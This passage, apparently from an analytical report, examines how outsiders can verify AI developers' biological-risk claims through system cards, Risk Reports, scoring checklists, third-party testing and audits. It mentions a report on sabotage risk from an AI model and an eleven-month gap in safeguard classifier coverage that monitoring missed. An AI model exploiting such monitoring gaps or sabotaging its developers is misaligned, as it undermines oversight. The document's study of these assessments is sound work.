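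That trial also provides a little evidence about a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, but a small comparison by a rival can't replace a proper assessment by Moonshot itself. Much less is public about how Chinese developers test for biological risk than about how Anthropic and OpenAI do.

Anyone testing these models also has to check that the answers come from the right one. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. A tester who uses a developer's online service could therefore be testing Claude instead. Running the downloaded weights avoids this problem, so open models are easier for outsiders to examine, even though they are harder to monitor.

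### What a low count of cases means

The number of cases a company detects depends on much more than the number of people who attempt something dangerous:

detected cases = attempts × share made on monitored services × share that monitoring flags × share that investigators recognise

If any of the three shares is close to zero, the count will be low however many people are trying. An invented example shows how little a count of zero can prove. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of detection. The chance of missing all of 28 attempts would be:

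0.9²⁸ ≈ 5%

A company that had detected nothing could therefore be reasonably confident only that there had been fewer than about 30 attempts. If it caught half of all attempts, it could be about as confident that there had been fewer than five. A low count is reassuring only if the company knows roughly what share of attempts it misses.

The number of cases a company reports also rises when it searches more thoroughly. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for harm. Without such a search, a company might report no such efforts.

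Anthropic's five detected cases show that some working scientists want help from American models with sensitive research and will go to considerable trouble to get it. The cases don't show how many people want to build a weapon, which is the number missing from estimates of expected harm. They also don't measure uplift, because nobody knows how far the scientists would have got without Claude.

Companies could make their counts of detected cases more informative by publishing how much of their traffic they monitor and how many planted test cases their systems catch. For eleven months, normal monitoring covered none of the traffic on the contractor platforms, so it would have detected no cases there regardless of what people asked.

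## What developers publish and what a reader can check

An outside biologist who wanted to check whether OpenAI was right to release GPT-6 Astra would rely mainly on the system card. It describes OpenAI's tests, gives Astra's scores, summarises the safeguards and reports that the company's leaders considered them sufficient. OpenAI did not publish the threat scenarios, most of the test questions or the internal reports behind the decision.

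A company's conclusion that a model is safe to release depends on several claims. The company must have put the threshold in the right place and chosen tests that measure the ability the threshold describes. Its testers must have brought out everything the model can do and scored it accurately. The safeguards must work and must run on all the traffic they should cover. The people who approved the release must have followed the company's policy. An outsider can check some of these claims fairly well and others hardly at all.

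### The documents

A system card usually covers one model or a family of related models. Companies sometimes correct the cards after publishing them. Nineteen days after Astra's release, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had set up the original test incorrectly. The safeguards section of Astra's card is a "public summary" of an internal report and leaves out details that might help an attacker.

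Google DeepMind publishes model cards too. For some recent models, including Gemini 3 Pro, it has published a separate report that applies its Frontier Safety Framework to the model.

Anthropic publishes both system cards and Risk Reports. Under its current policy, it issues a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its released models and some it uses only internally. Each report must describe the models' abilities and safeguards, judge how much risk remains, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. In the first report, from February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones "low", with substantial uncertainty.

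A Risk Report can be up to 30 days out of date when it appears. The August 2026 report described the situation on July 15. Mowshowitz thought that delay would have been fine a year earlier but now seemed quite long.

Anthropic says it may redact parts of a Risk Report to meet legal duties or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, and that it may have other reasons. It promises to disclose each redaction and to try to give a brief reason, but warns that many of these reasons will be very general. The February report's table of contents lists one appendix only as "Appendix redacted". At least 200 employees receive the full text, so a misleading redaction could draw criticism from many people inside the company.

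The policy also defines a "significantly redacted" report as one whose public version doesn't let a reader meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. That is a good standard, but Anthropic's executives, board and trust decide whether a report meets it.

When a report has visible redactions, a reader can see where something is missing and ask about it, but a reader of a summary like OpenAI's can't tell how much the company left out.

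### Where a reader could find a mistake

The table shows what a reader can usually learn about each claim from OpenAI's and Anthropic's public documents.

| Claim | Usually published | Usually withheld | Could a reader find an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold is in the right place | Its wording and a general account of the attacker | Detailed attack scenarios | Gaps and vague wording, yes; wrong assumptions about attackers, rarely |
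| The tests measure the dangerous ability | Each test's subject and format | Most questions and answer keys | Missing subjects, yes; bad questions, rarely |
| Testers brought out the model's full ability | Some of the tools and settings | Prompts and the effort spent | Rarely |
| The scores are accurate | Scores and many of the human comparisons | The model's answers | Only when published figures conflict |
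| The safeguards work | Some block rates and results of attacks | Filter details and successful attacks | Partly, by trying the product |
| The safeguards run everywhere | A general description | Logs and the share of traffic covered | Almost never |
| The decision followed the policy | The policy and the outcome | Internal reports and advice | Missing documents, yes; poor reasoning, rarely |

Readers can criticise a threshold's wording without inside knowledge, but the assumptions about attackers behind it are much harder to check. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic assume that an attacker would need repeated help over many steps, but keep their detailed scenarios private. When Stelling and colleagues examined twelve frameworks, they found concrete attack scenarios only in those of Meta and xAI. None of the twelve companies published estimates of how likely or severe its scenarios were.

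A reader needs to know what the developer tested before judging whether the tests fit the threshold. A working group described by NTI (2026), a nonprofit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, distinguishes tests of a model, of a system built around it, of the safeguards, and of how access to AI changes what people can do. None of these directly measures biological risk. A reader can see when a developer has used the wrong kind of test or none at all, as with the chemistry tests missing from Astra's system card. Faults within a test are much harder to see. OpenAI found the accidental clue in its protein-binding test only because its staff could read the models' transcripts.

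A published score allows some useful arithmetic. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

On ProtocolQA, the test about faulty laboratory protocols, Astra scored 45.37% on 108 questions, with its refusals counted as correct. The margin of error is about nine points, so Astra might have scored anywhere from 36% to 55% on another set of equally hard questions. OpenAI was right that Astra scored below the 54% threshold on this set, but the result doesn't clearly show that Astra's ability is below OpenAI's threshold. The threshold is also uncertain because it comes from only 19 scientists.

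Published results on safeguards can be hard to reconcile. In OpenAI's test of its most severe category of biology requests, Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safe responses. OpenAI also reports that SecureBio tested a version with safeguards and found that it refused only 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse. Both results can be true because the requests were different and a response can be safe by OpenAI's standard without being a refusal by SecureBio's. But a reader who hasn't seen the requests can't tell whether the answers to the remaining 17.1% were harmless replies to borderline questions or harmful ones.

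*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report published by GovAI, points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective or to compare them between models.

Ordinary users can test the released product to some extent. A virologist can easily check whether it blocks legitimate questions. Checking for dangerous answers is harder because the user must know enough to recognise one and might lose their account for trying. Even a thorough test of the public product wouldn't have revealed that Anthropic's classifiers were off for its contractors.

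The easiest policy breach for a reader to spot is a missing document. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. It is much harder to tell whether the people who approved a release considered the evidence properly. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but that review checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were good.

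How much each gap matters depends on the threshold. OpenAI already treats Astra as High, so a small mistake in the ProtocolQA score would have little effect on how the company handles the model. The safety of the release depends mainly on the safeguards, and outsiders can hardly check whether those are running. The missing details about elicitation matter more at Critical, because OpenAI relies on low scores to rule out that threshold.

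### The STREAM checklist

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is the most detailed proposal for what developers should publish about their automated chemical and biological tests. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, nonprofits and AI companies, and drew up 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Relevance to the threat:** which danger the test relates to, which results would suggest or rule out a dangerous ability, and an example question with an answer.
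- **Construction and grading:** how many questions there are, what form they take, and who or what marks the answers.
- **Elicitation:** which version of the model the developer tested, which safeguards were on, and how the testers tried to get the best results.
- **Performance:** the scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- **Comparison:** how people did on the same test, or why a human comparison wouldn't make sense.
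- **Interpretation:** what the developer concluded, what evidence would have changed its mind, what it expects from its next models, how long staff had to study the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed.

The criteria cover only the quality of the reporting. A developer could meet most of them by perfectly describing a useless test, but readers could then see that the test was useless.

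Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Usually two of the researchers scored each test independently, then all three discussed the results and asked the companies to point out any mistakes. The checklist has 23 criteria if alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, are counted together. For eight criteria, at least one report met the criterion fully. For another eight, at least one report met it partly but none did so fully. No report met the other seven.

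Results varied even between tests in the same report. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, but 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

Some of the missing details would have changed how readers understood the scores. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology troubleshooting test, which suggested that o3 was no better. But OpenAI had used an easier version with one correct answer per question. On the harder version that SecureBio recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could hardly have warned readers about this, because SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out.

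Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. The experts took a harder version of one test than the model did, so that comparison is less exact. Of the three companies, only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for the virology test.

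Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Readers can't tell from the description whether the questions asked for facts, plans or detailed technical reasoning, and these would imply very different levels of danger. One example, with the agent's name removed, would have made this much clearer.

The seven criteria that nobody met included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full, and saying what results would have led to a different conclusion. The last is useful mainly because it limits what a company can argue afterwards. If OpenAI had said in advance that passing two of its four Critical tests would make a model Critical, it would have to explain any later decision to ignore two passes. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons to weigh all the evidence together, and they don't ask for a binding rule.

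Their study covers only three reports and leaves out trials with people and attempts by experts to misuse a model. They chose companies that were among the most open, so reporting across the industry was probably worse. They also thought reports were getting more detailed, and OpenAI's Astra card supports this. In it, OpenAI uses SecureBio's harder scoring for the virology test, gives a threshold for every biology test and explains where each threshold came from. But OpenAI doesn't explain how it would have classified Astra if the model had passed one or two of the Critical tests.

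### What the industry thinks should stay private

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts information about biological tests into three tiers, based on discussions among the large developers in the Forum.

| Tier | Who should see it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general methods, models tested, participants' backgrounds, example tasks, main findings, limitations |
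| 2 | Trusted experts, governments and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, outline of how testers enhanced the model |
| 3 | The developer and others who need it to control the risk | Specific weaknesses, training data, private test sets |

The Forum's rule is to share information more widely only with high confidence that doing so won't create an information hazard or an attention hazard. An information hazard is a fact that could itself help an attacker. An attention hazard arises when a publication shows attackers that an approach is worth trying, even if it doesn't explain how. Some items move between tiers depending on the results. For example, a developer might normally name the model it tested, but not if the test found a weakness anyone could exploit.

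The first tier includes an example question from each automated test, with any hazardous details removed, and a human score for comparison in studies that involve people. The Forum published the tiers in March 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all Forum members, published the three reports in the STREAM study between April and June. Reed and colleagues found no example questions in any of them, even though the Forum had considered such questions safe to publish.

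The experts the Forum consulted disagreed about whether developers should publish their elicitation methods, which are the ways they enhance a model for testing. Many wanted the methods published because a low score means little without that information. Others worried that publishing them would teach attackers how to get better performance from the same model. The Forum put an outline of the methods in the second tier and suggested that developers could still tell the public how many hours they had spent on elicitation, or name general techniques such as giving the model tools.

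Some experts also thought developers should publish more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Outsiders need the details to check the claim, and if it is true, the details contain little hazardous material. By this reasoning, OpenAI should be more open about the tests it uses to rule out Critical capability than about its tests for High capability. But if the company is wrong about the model, the details it publishes might be dangerous.

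### Which omissions secrecy can justify

Developers usually withhold information because publishing it could help an attacker or a competitor, or spoil a test. Each is a good reason to withhold some information, but developers can easily apply it too widely.

The danger to the public justifies withholding detailed attack scenarios, questions that name dangerous agents, and jailbreaks that still work. It may also justify hiding exactly what a filter blocks. It doesn't justify leaving out the number of questions, the range of possible scores, how many times the testers ran each test, or whether anyone on the review committee disagreed, because an attacker could do very little with this information. The share of traffic that the classifiers cover is a harder case. A company shouldn't tell attackers which of its systems lack classifiers, but it could publish an overall figure after closing the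 gap.

The risk of contamination justifies keeping most test questions private, but publishing a single example would do little damage. Contamination also stops mattering once a developer retires a test, so the developer could then publish any questions that aren't hazardous. Publishing the data from a test still in use, such as the SHP2 protein test, would make it much less useful for testing future models, even though that test involves no dangerous organism.

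When a developer withholds details, trade secrecy is the hardest reason for an outsider to assess. A developer can reasonably protect its training methods and the software it builds around a model, but it could often say how much effort it spent without revealing the method. OpenAI did this for its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra, reporting that one part of the work used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on a standard type of AI chip. A comparable figure for elicitation in the biology tests would help readers judge how seriously to take a low score.

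Anthropic said in its February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 that it removed commercially sensitive text when the public benefit of publishing didn't justify the cost. This principle is sensible, but the company is weighing the public's benefit against its own cost, and a reader can't tell whether the missing text was a trade secret or an embarrassing result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites the drug company Merck, which concealed worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

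McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer that has to withhold a detail from the public, for any of the three reasons, should show it to an independent third party and publish that party's statement about it. Outside organisations already do something similar, as when METR read five redacted passages for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, or when SecureBio publishes its own findings alongside a company's. Withholding a detail from everyone is therefore hard to justify, since a developer can usually show even a dangerous or valuable one to one trusted reader.

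### Scoring the frameworks themselves

A reader can't tell whether a decision followed a policy if the policy is too vague to violate. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, tested twelve frameworks for this vagueness.

SaferAI divided its 65 criteria into four equally weighted areas: finding risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governing the company's decisions. It scored each criterion from 0%, if the framework didn't mention it, to 100%, if the company couldn't reasonably do better. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more checked the results. SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check its judgments far more easily than those of the companies it assessed.

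| Developer | Overall score | Highest-scoring area | Lowest-scoring area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Governance (49%) | Analysing risks (21%) |
| OpenAI | 33% | Treating risks (38%) | Analysing risks (28%) |
| G42 | 24% | Governance (38%) | Finding risks (17%) |
| Meta | 21% | Analysing risks (27%) | Governance (15%) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Treating risks (27%) | Governance (12%) |
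| Microsoft | 18% | Treating risks (28%) | Finding risks (7%) |
| Amazon | 18% | Treating risks (23%) | Finding risks (11%) |
| xAI | 16% | Finding risks (22%) | Treating risks (5%) |
| NVIDIA | 16% | Governance (23%) | Analysing risks (11%) |
| Magic | 11% | Analysing risks (14%) | Treating risks (8%) |
| Naver | 10% | Governance (18%) | Finding and analysing risks (7% each) |
| Cohere | 8% | Treating risks (12%) | Analysing risks (5%) |
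| Median | 18% | Treating risks (21%) | Finding risks (16%) |
| Best existing practice on every criterion | 54% | Governance (75%) | Analysing risks (39%) |

A company that matched the last row would do best on governance, scoring 75% against a median of 20%. Companies could close much of that gap without new science, for example by appointing a senior risk officer or setting up an internal audit. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Analysing risks is harder, and even a company that copied all the best practices would score only 39%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

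Small differences in the ranking mean very little. If every criterion counted equally, raising one of them from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to the overall score. Three such changes would put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. SaferAI also helped G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, write the framework that SaferAI later scored and ranked third. SaferAI disclosed its role, and that role doesn't show that the score is wrong.

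The scores cover only written promises, so a framework could earn points for setting a threshold that was far too high. The focus on promises also partly explains why this ranking differs from others. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework was more explicit. AI Lab Watch looked at a wider range of evidence and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

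The scores also leave out companies that hadn't published a framework. When Stelling and colleagues wrote, six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had promised at the 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one but hadn't. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published a framework.

Several of the scores are now out of date. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause, which would probably lower its score for treating risks. It has also introduced Risk Reports, and in April 2026 it recorded that its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews of them. These changes might raise its score for governance. Google DeepMind and Meta have also revised their frameworks, and OpenAI is rewriting its own.

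Revisions can also make it harder to hold a company to its commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened some commitments without a clear explanation. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. Anthropic publishes a log of changes to its policy, so readers can at least find and debate the changes.

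## Testing and review by outsiders

Outsiders can check more of a developer's claims when the developer gives them something it withholds from the public, such as a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests or the full text of a report. The term "third-party evaluation" is often used for three different services. A tester uses the model and reports what it can do. A reviewer reads the developer's argument and the private evidence behind it, and judges whether the conclusion follows. An auditor checks whether the developer followed its policy.

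| Service | What the outsider needs | What the outsider can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | A near-final model, a helpful-only version, and time | Abilities the model definitely has, and how often it refuses | Whether someone else could get more out of it |
| Review | The unredacted report, the data behind it, and answers to questions | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Whether the tests themselves went as the company describes |
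| Audit | Internal records and access to staff | Whether the required steps took place | Whether the company carried them out well |

Testing can show that a model gives dangerous help but can't rule it out, because a tester who fails to get such help may only have needed more time or better prompts. Reviewers usually have to trust the developer's scores, since they read about the tests instead of repeating them.

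### SecureBio's tests of GPT-6 Astra

SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the Virology Capabilities Test, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. According to OpenAI, SecureBio had access to a pre-release version of the model, a helpful-only version and two versions with safeguards. OpenAI switched off its production classifiers for the capability tests so they wouldn't block answers.

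The table gives the main scores as OpenAI reported them, except for GPT-5.6 Sol's virology score. That score comes from SecureBio's report on the model, for a run without OpenAI's Codex software.

| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | About 54% | 57.8% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Knowledge of human pathogens | 66.5% | 65.9% |
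| World-Class Bio | Knowledge that only a handful of specialists have | 67.6% | 61.6% |
| ReproBAIT | Rebuilding published biological AI models | 69% | 83% (helpful-only) |
| Advanced Screening Evasion | Getting past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders | 0.726 (helpful-only) | 0.728 (helpful-only) |

Astra's biological knowledge had barely changed from the older model's, and it did worse on the rarest knowledge. This supports OpenAI's explanation that the large jumps in some of its own test scores came mostly from safety training. The clear gain was on ReproBAIT, which requires the model to carry out a long technical project by itself.

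OpenAI and SecureBio both ran the Virology Capabilities Test on Astra, so their results can be compared directly once the different treatment of refusals is taken out. If *c* is the share of questions the model answered correctly and *r* is the share it refused, then:

OpenAI's adjusted score = c + r

SecureBio's score = c ÷ (1 − r)

SecureBio's method can never give the higher score of the two. OpenAI reported 55.78% before adjustment and 63.11% after, which means that Astra refused about 7.3% of the questions. SecureBio's method applied to OpenAI's results gives:

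0.5578 ÷ (1 − 0.0733) ≈ 60.2%

SecureBio measured 57.8%. The 2.4-point difference from OpenAI's result could easily come from different settings, a slightly different version of the model, or chance, so SecureBio's result on this test supports OpenAI's.

However, both organisations used SecureBio's questions. Their agreement is good evidence that OpenAI ran and marked the test properly, but not that the questions are a good guide to weapons risk. SecureBio also took its knowledge scores from the ordinary pre-release model. It could have avoided the correction for refusals by running the same questions on the helpful-only version.

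The SecureBio results that OpenAI published include none of the four prediction tests that OpenAI uses for its Critical threshold. Independent repeats of those tests would be the most useful, because OpenAI relies on low scores in them to conclude that Astra isn't Critical. SecureBio's results on longer projects also bear on that threshold, but they are hard to interpret because GPT-5.6 Sol has two reported ReproBAIT scores. OpenAI gives the model's score as 69% "across the same six tasks" as Astra, while SecureBio had earlier reported that the model recovered 82% of the published performance on average. The two figures probably cover different tasks or different versions of the model. Comparing Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on identical tasks is the better method, and it shows a gain of 14 points for Astra, compared with one point if the earlier figure is used.

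### What testers notice beyond the scores

SecureBio's staff also test the models by hand. Specialists in virology, molecular biology and bioinformatics questioned the helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol and concluded that it gave "meaningful expert uplift on dual-use tasks", which are tasks with both harmless and harmful uses. They thought a person still had to supply judgement and perspective.

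Their finding falls well short of OpenAI's definition of Critical, and they reached it without a control group. But researchers have run very few trials with experts, so the impressions of specialists who have used an unrestricted model are some of the best evidence available on how much models help experts.

Specialists can also correct a score that is too alarming. In the test about DNA suppliers' checks, the helpful-only Astra produced the first answer SecureBio had seen that got full marks on both criteria. SecureBio's experts then read the answer and found possible problems with its efficiency and reliability, so they were unsure whether it would work in practice.

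Testers can examine safeguards too. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with BioTIER, a collection of harmless, dual-use and high-risk requests. The model responded correctly to 99% of the harmless requests but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, whereas the best models refuse more than 90%. SecureBio published this result in the post where it thanked OpenAI for access, which is some evidence that it will report findings a developer won't like. However, it ran the test after OpenAI had released the model to its first customers, a limited set of organisations, on June 26, 2026.

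### What METR learned from private evidence

The most revealing published review concerns a different danger, the risk that AI systems will automate scientific research. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and all less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined that argument. Anthropic shared private material with METR for the review, and METR also used some non-public information from an earlier review.

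METR judged that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion. Many of METR's objections were to an internal survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey had too few participants, answer options that were too coarse and badly framed questions. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

METR also found that Anthropic's summary had mistakenly counted one person's blank answer as a negative one. An error like this can matter when the argument is that almost nobody said yes. In a hypothetical survey of 20 people, for example, one answer is 5% of the total. An ordinary reader probably could not have spotted the mistake, because finding it requires the individual responses.

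METR could have made some of its other criticisms without private access, by thinking carefully about the threat. For example, it argued that Anthropic had concentrated on full automation and overlooked the possibility that models could substantially speed up AI research before they could do all of it.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. By the time it wrote the review, METR had run its own tests, and Opus 4.6 had been in use for a while without any public reports that the model had automated a key field. METR says it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had only had the evidence in the original report.

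That kind of later evidence would help much less with biological weapons. If a model could automate a field of research, thousands of legitimate users would have reason to try, and some would talk about it. Very few people try to build a weapon, and those who do keep quiet. A badly supported finding that a model can't help them could therefore stand for years with nothing to confirm or contradict it, so it is more important that the original argument is sound.

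METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so it wrote one review of the text it first received and another that anticipated the changes. It recommends that readers use the first. If METR had published only the second, Anthropic's corrections would have hidden the weaknesses METR had found.

### The access a biological review would need

METR's 2025 pilot review of an Anthropic report on sabotage gives a good idea of what a reviewer needs. Anthropic provided:

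- the unredacted report;
- an unredacted draft of a critical review by one of its own teams;
- unredacted sample data from earlier tests of its models' behaviour;
- the internal evidence it had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 hadn't crossed a threshold for autonomy.

The draft by Anthropic's team may be the most useful item on the list. Employees know where the evidence is weak, and an outsider who reads their objections can check whether the company addressed or omitted them.

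For a biological threshold, the equivalent material would include the detailed attack scenarios, the graders' individual scores, and the conversations in which experts tried to misuse the model. SecureBio described a similar arrangement in its report on a recent Anthropic Risk Report. An assessor would receive all the non-public data behind a finding and answers to follow-up questions, then publish conclusions about the risk. This seems feasible even for very sensitive material, because a trusted biologist can read an attack scenario without anyone publishing it.

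### The Mythos 5.1 finding, seen from outside

Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have had that kind of access when reviewing its finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 hadn't reached CB-2. The outside reviewers who agreed with the finding in September 2026 used only what the company had published, and their criticisms show how much an outsider can assess without private evidence.

The reviewers thought that Anthropic might have relied on the judgments of fewer than ten experts. Only three gave feedback on the model's help with chemical weapons, so one unusually sceptical or impressionable person could change the overall assessment.

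They could also compare the resources that Anthropic gave to people and to the model. In one automated test, the task was to model and design sequences of RNA, a molecule related to DNA. The human participants had two to three hours. The model had a two-hour budget for using tools, a graphics processor and one million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. The reviewers put the price of that many tokens at about $50 and a suitable researcher's pay at $150 to $250 an hour:

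- Least human time at the lowest rate: 2 × $150 = $300
- Most human time at the highest rate: 3 × $250 = $750

Counting only wages and tokens, the budget for the people was therefore 6 to 15 times the model's. The reviewers estimated 2 to 10 times, presumably because they also counted the cost of the processor. Models often do better on hard tasks when they can work for longer, so a low score might partly reflect a small budget. The reviewers asked Anthropic to raise the model's budget, show how the score changed as the budget rose, or justify the current level.

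They couldn't tell whether the small token budget had held Mythos 5.1 back. A reviewer with the transcripts could probably find out in an afternoon by checking whether the model ran out of tokens partway through or finished early with a poor answer.

The reviewers were most concerned about the lack of an outside assessor. Anthropic had given other organisations a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to examine other dangers, including the risk of the model acting on its own, but it disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risk. In 2025, it had cited outside testers' impressions when deciding how to protect Claude Opus 4, a much weaker model. Anthropic now relies more on subjective judgment and is less confident in its findings, so it has more reason to seek a second opinion than it did then.

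Public evidence gave good reasons to doubt the finding, but the reviewers had no way to resolve those doubts. They agreed with Anthropic partly because its account was plausible, and they might also have agreed with a company that had described the same tests selectively.

### Claude's review of Anthropic's report

Anthropic had its own model, Claude Mythos 5, review a draft of its August 2026 Risk Report, which gave the reviewer wide access but no independence. The Next Web reports that the model checked the draft against internal messages, documents and code for anything that Anthropic had misrepresented, left out or redacted too heavily. The process took 24 minutes.

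The resulting review described the section it covered as candid and largely faithful, but included three criticisms. One part of the report was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic had also redacted a whole incident that it could have described in general terms. The company published these criticisms and called them fair, but didn't rewrite the report to address them.

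A model can cheaply search far more material than a human reviewer could read, and other developers could use the same method. But Anthropic trained the model, chose what it could see and decided whether to publish the result. The review is therefore useful mainly for the specific omissions it identified, which a human reviewer with the same access could confirm, and its overall verdict deserves much less weight.

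### Audits of whether a company followed its policy

Anthropic promises a yearly outside review of its main procedural commitments, many of which are easy to check. For this review, an auditor needs records more than access to the model. The auditor can check whether Anthropic published a Risk Report within the promised three to six months, whether at least 200 employees received the unredacted text, and whether the board got its quarterly updates on suspected violations.

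But a company could pass such a review with a perfect record even if its experts had made a serious mistake about a model, as long as the right people had signed the required documents.

No completed outside compliance review from 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. In the clause promising the review, Anthropic doesn't commit to publishing the results, so there may be one the public hasn't seen. Information about the known lapses from the policy's first year comes from the company's review of itself.

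A broader audit could have uncovered the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers if it had checked whether the safeguards were operating, not just whether meetings were held and reports written. Testing the public product or closely reading the February 2026 Risk Report would not have revealed the gap. An auditor who asked for classifier logs from every system that served the models would probably have found it quickly, because the contractors' platforms had none.

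### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

Assessors depend on access, and sometimes money, from the companies they assess. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI models, has written a standard called AEF-1 to protect assessors' independence. SecureBio helped develop the standard and has published an account of how it applies the rules. Anthropic has its own rules for outside reviews of its Risk Reports.

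| | SecureBio's practice under AEF-1 | Anthropic's rules for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Some companies pay the costs of testing; SecureBio discloses this, and payment never depends on the results | Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic |
| Choice | SecureBio can decline work or change its methods | Anthropic selects the reviewers, consults its board and needs the trust's approval |
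| Access | SecureBio requests a near-final model and an unfiltered one, and discloses what it received | At least one reviewer sees each section, with only legally necessary redactions |
| Time | SecureBio discloses how long it had | Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days |
| Publication | SecureBio controls its own text; companies can identify confidential business information | Reviewers can publish criticism but not confidential information |

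Both sets of publication rules are fairly strong. Under SecureBio's rules, a developer may not remove a result for being unfavourable, and SecureBio says whether any redaction affects its conclusions. Anthropic's reviewers can publicly criticise the company's conduct during the review. They also judge whether its redactions are reasonable, which ordinary readers can't do.

Testers' financial ties to AI companies are harder to deal with. A payment that covers costs and doesn't depend on the result gives a tester little reason to distort a particular finding. But a tester that embarrasses a company may not be given the next model to test, and no code of conduct for testers can remove that pressure, because the company controls access. Anthropic tries to address this by ruling out reviewers whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on AI companies continuing to work with them.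 Taken literally, this rule would still allow a reviewer that got 90% of its income from those companies.

Anthropic is stricter about personal ties. Individual reviewers and anyone above them in their organisation may not have a financial interest in the company, or be a relative, partner or housemate of someone who works there. In a field as small as AI safety, these rules could exclude many of the most qualified people, but they are much clearer than the rule about revenue.

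An assessor may also have helped to build the tests it would be assessing. The nonprofit SecureBio co-developed several of the automated biological tests that Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview, according to *SecureBio*, a page of online notes on the model's system card. SecureBio would be badly placed to judge whether its own tests were good enough for the conclusions Anthropic drew from them, though this doesn't make its findings wrong. Hardly any organisation with the right expertise will have avoided such work, but Anthropic's rules allow it to divide a report among several reviewers, so it could ask a different one to judge those tests.

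SecureBio keeps some of its questions entirely private. It regularly compares a model's scores on those questions with the model's scores on questions that SecureBio runs for developers or shares with partners. A model that did much better on the non-private questions might have seen them in training. SecureBio also gives developers only overall scores, so that they can't train a model to improve on particular questions, and it forbids them to train on any part of its tests.

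### How much time assessors get

Developers set the timetable for tests before a release. SecureBio publishes how long it had access to a model and, if the time was too short, how that probably affected its judgment of the risk, so readers can give less weight to a rushed assessment.

Comments from Anthropic's outside reviewers can arrive too late to affect a decision. The company sends reviewers a Risk Report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days of their receiving it, so the board may have finished its discussion by then. Risk Reports also mostly cover models that the public is already using. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report, and that it may later require this.

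### When Anthropic has to accept a review

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a report both covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and omits so much from its public version that readers can't judge the conclusions.

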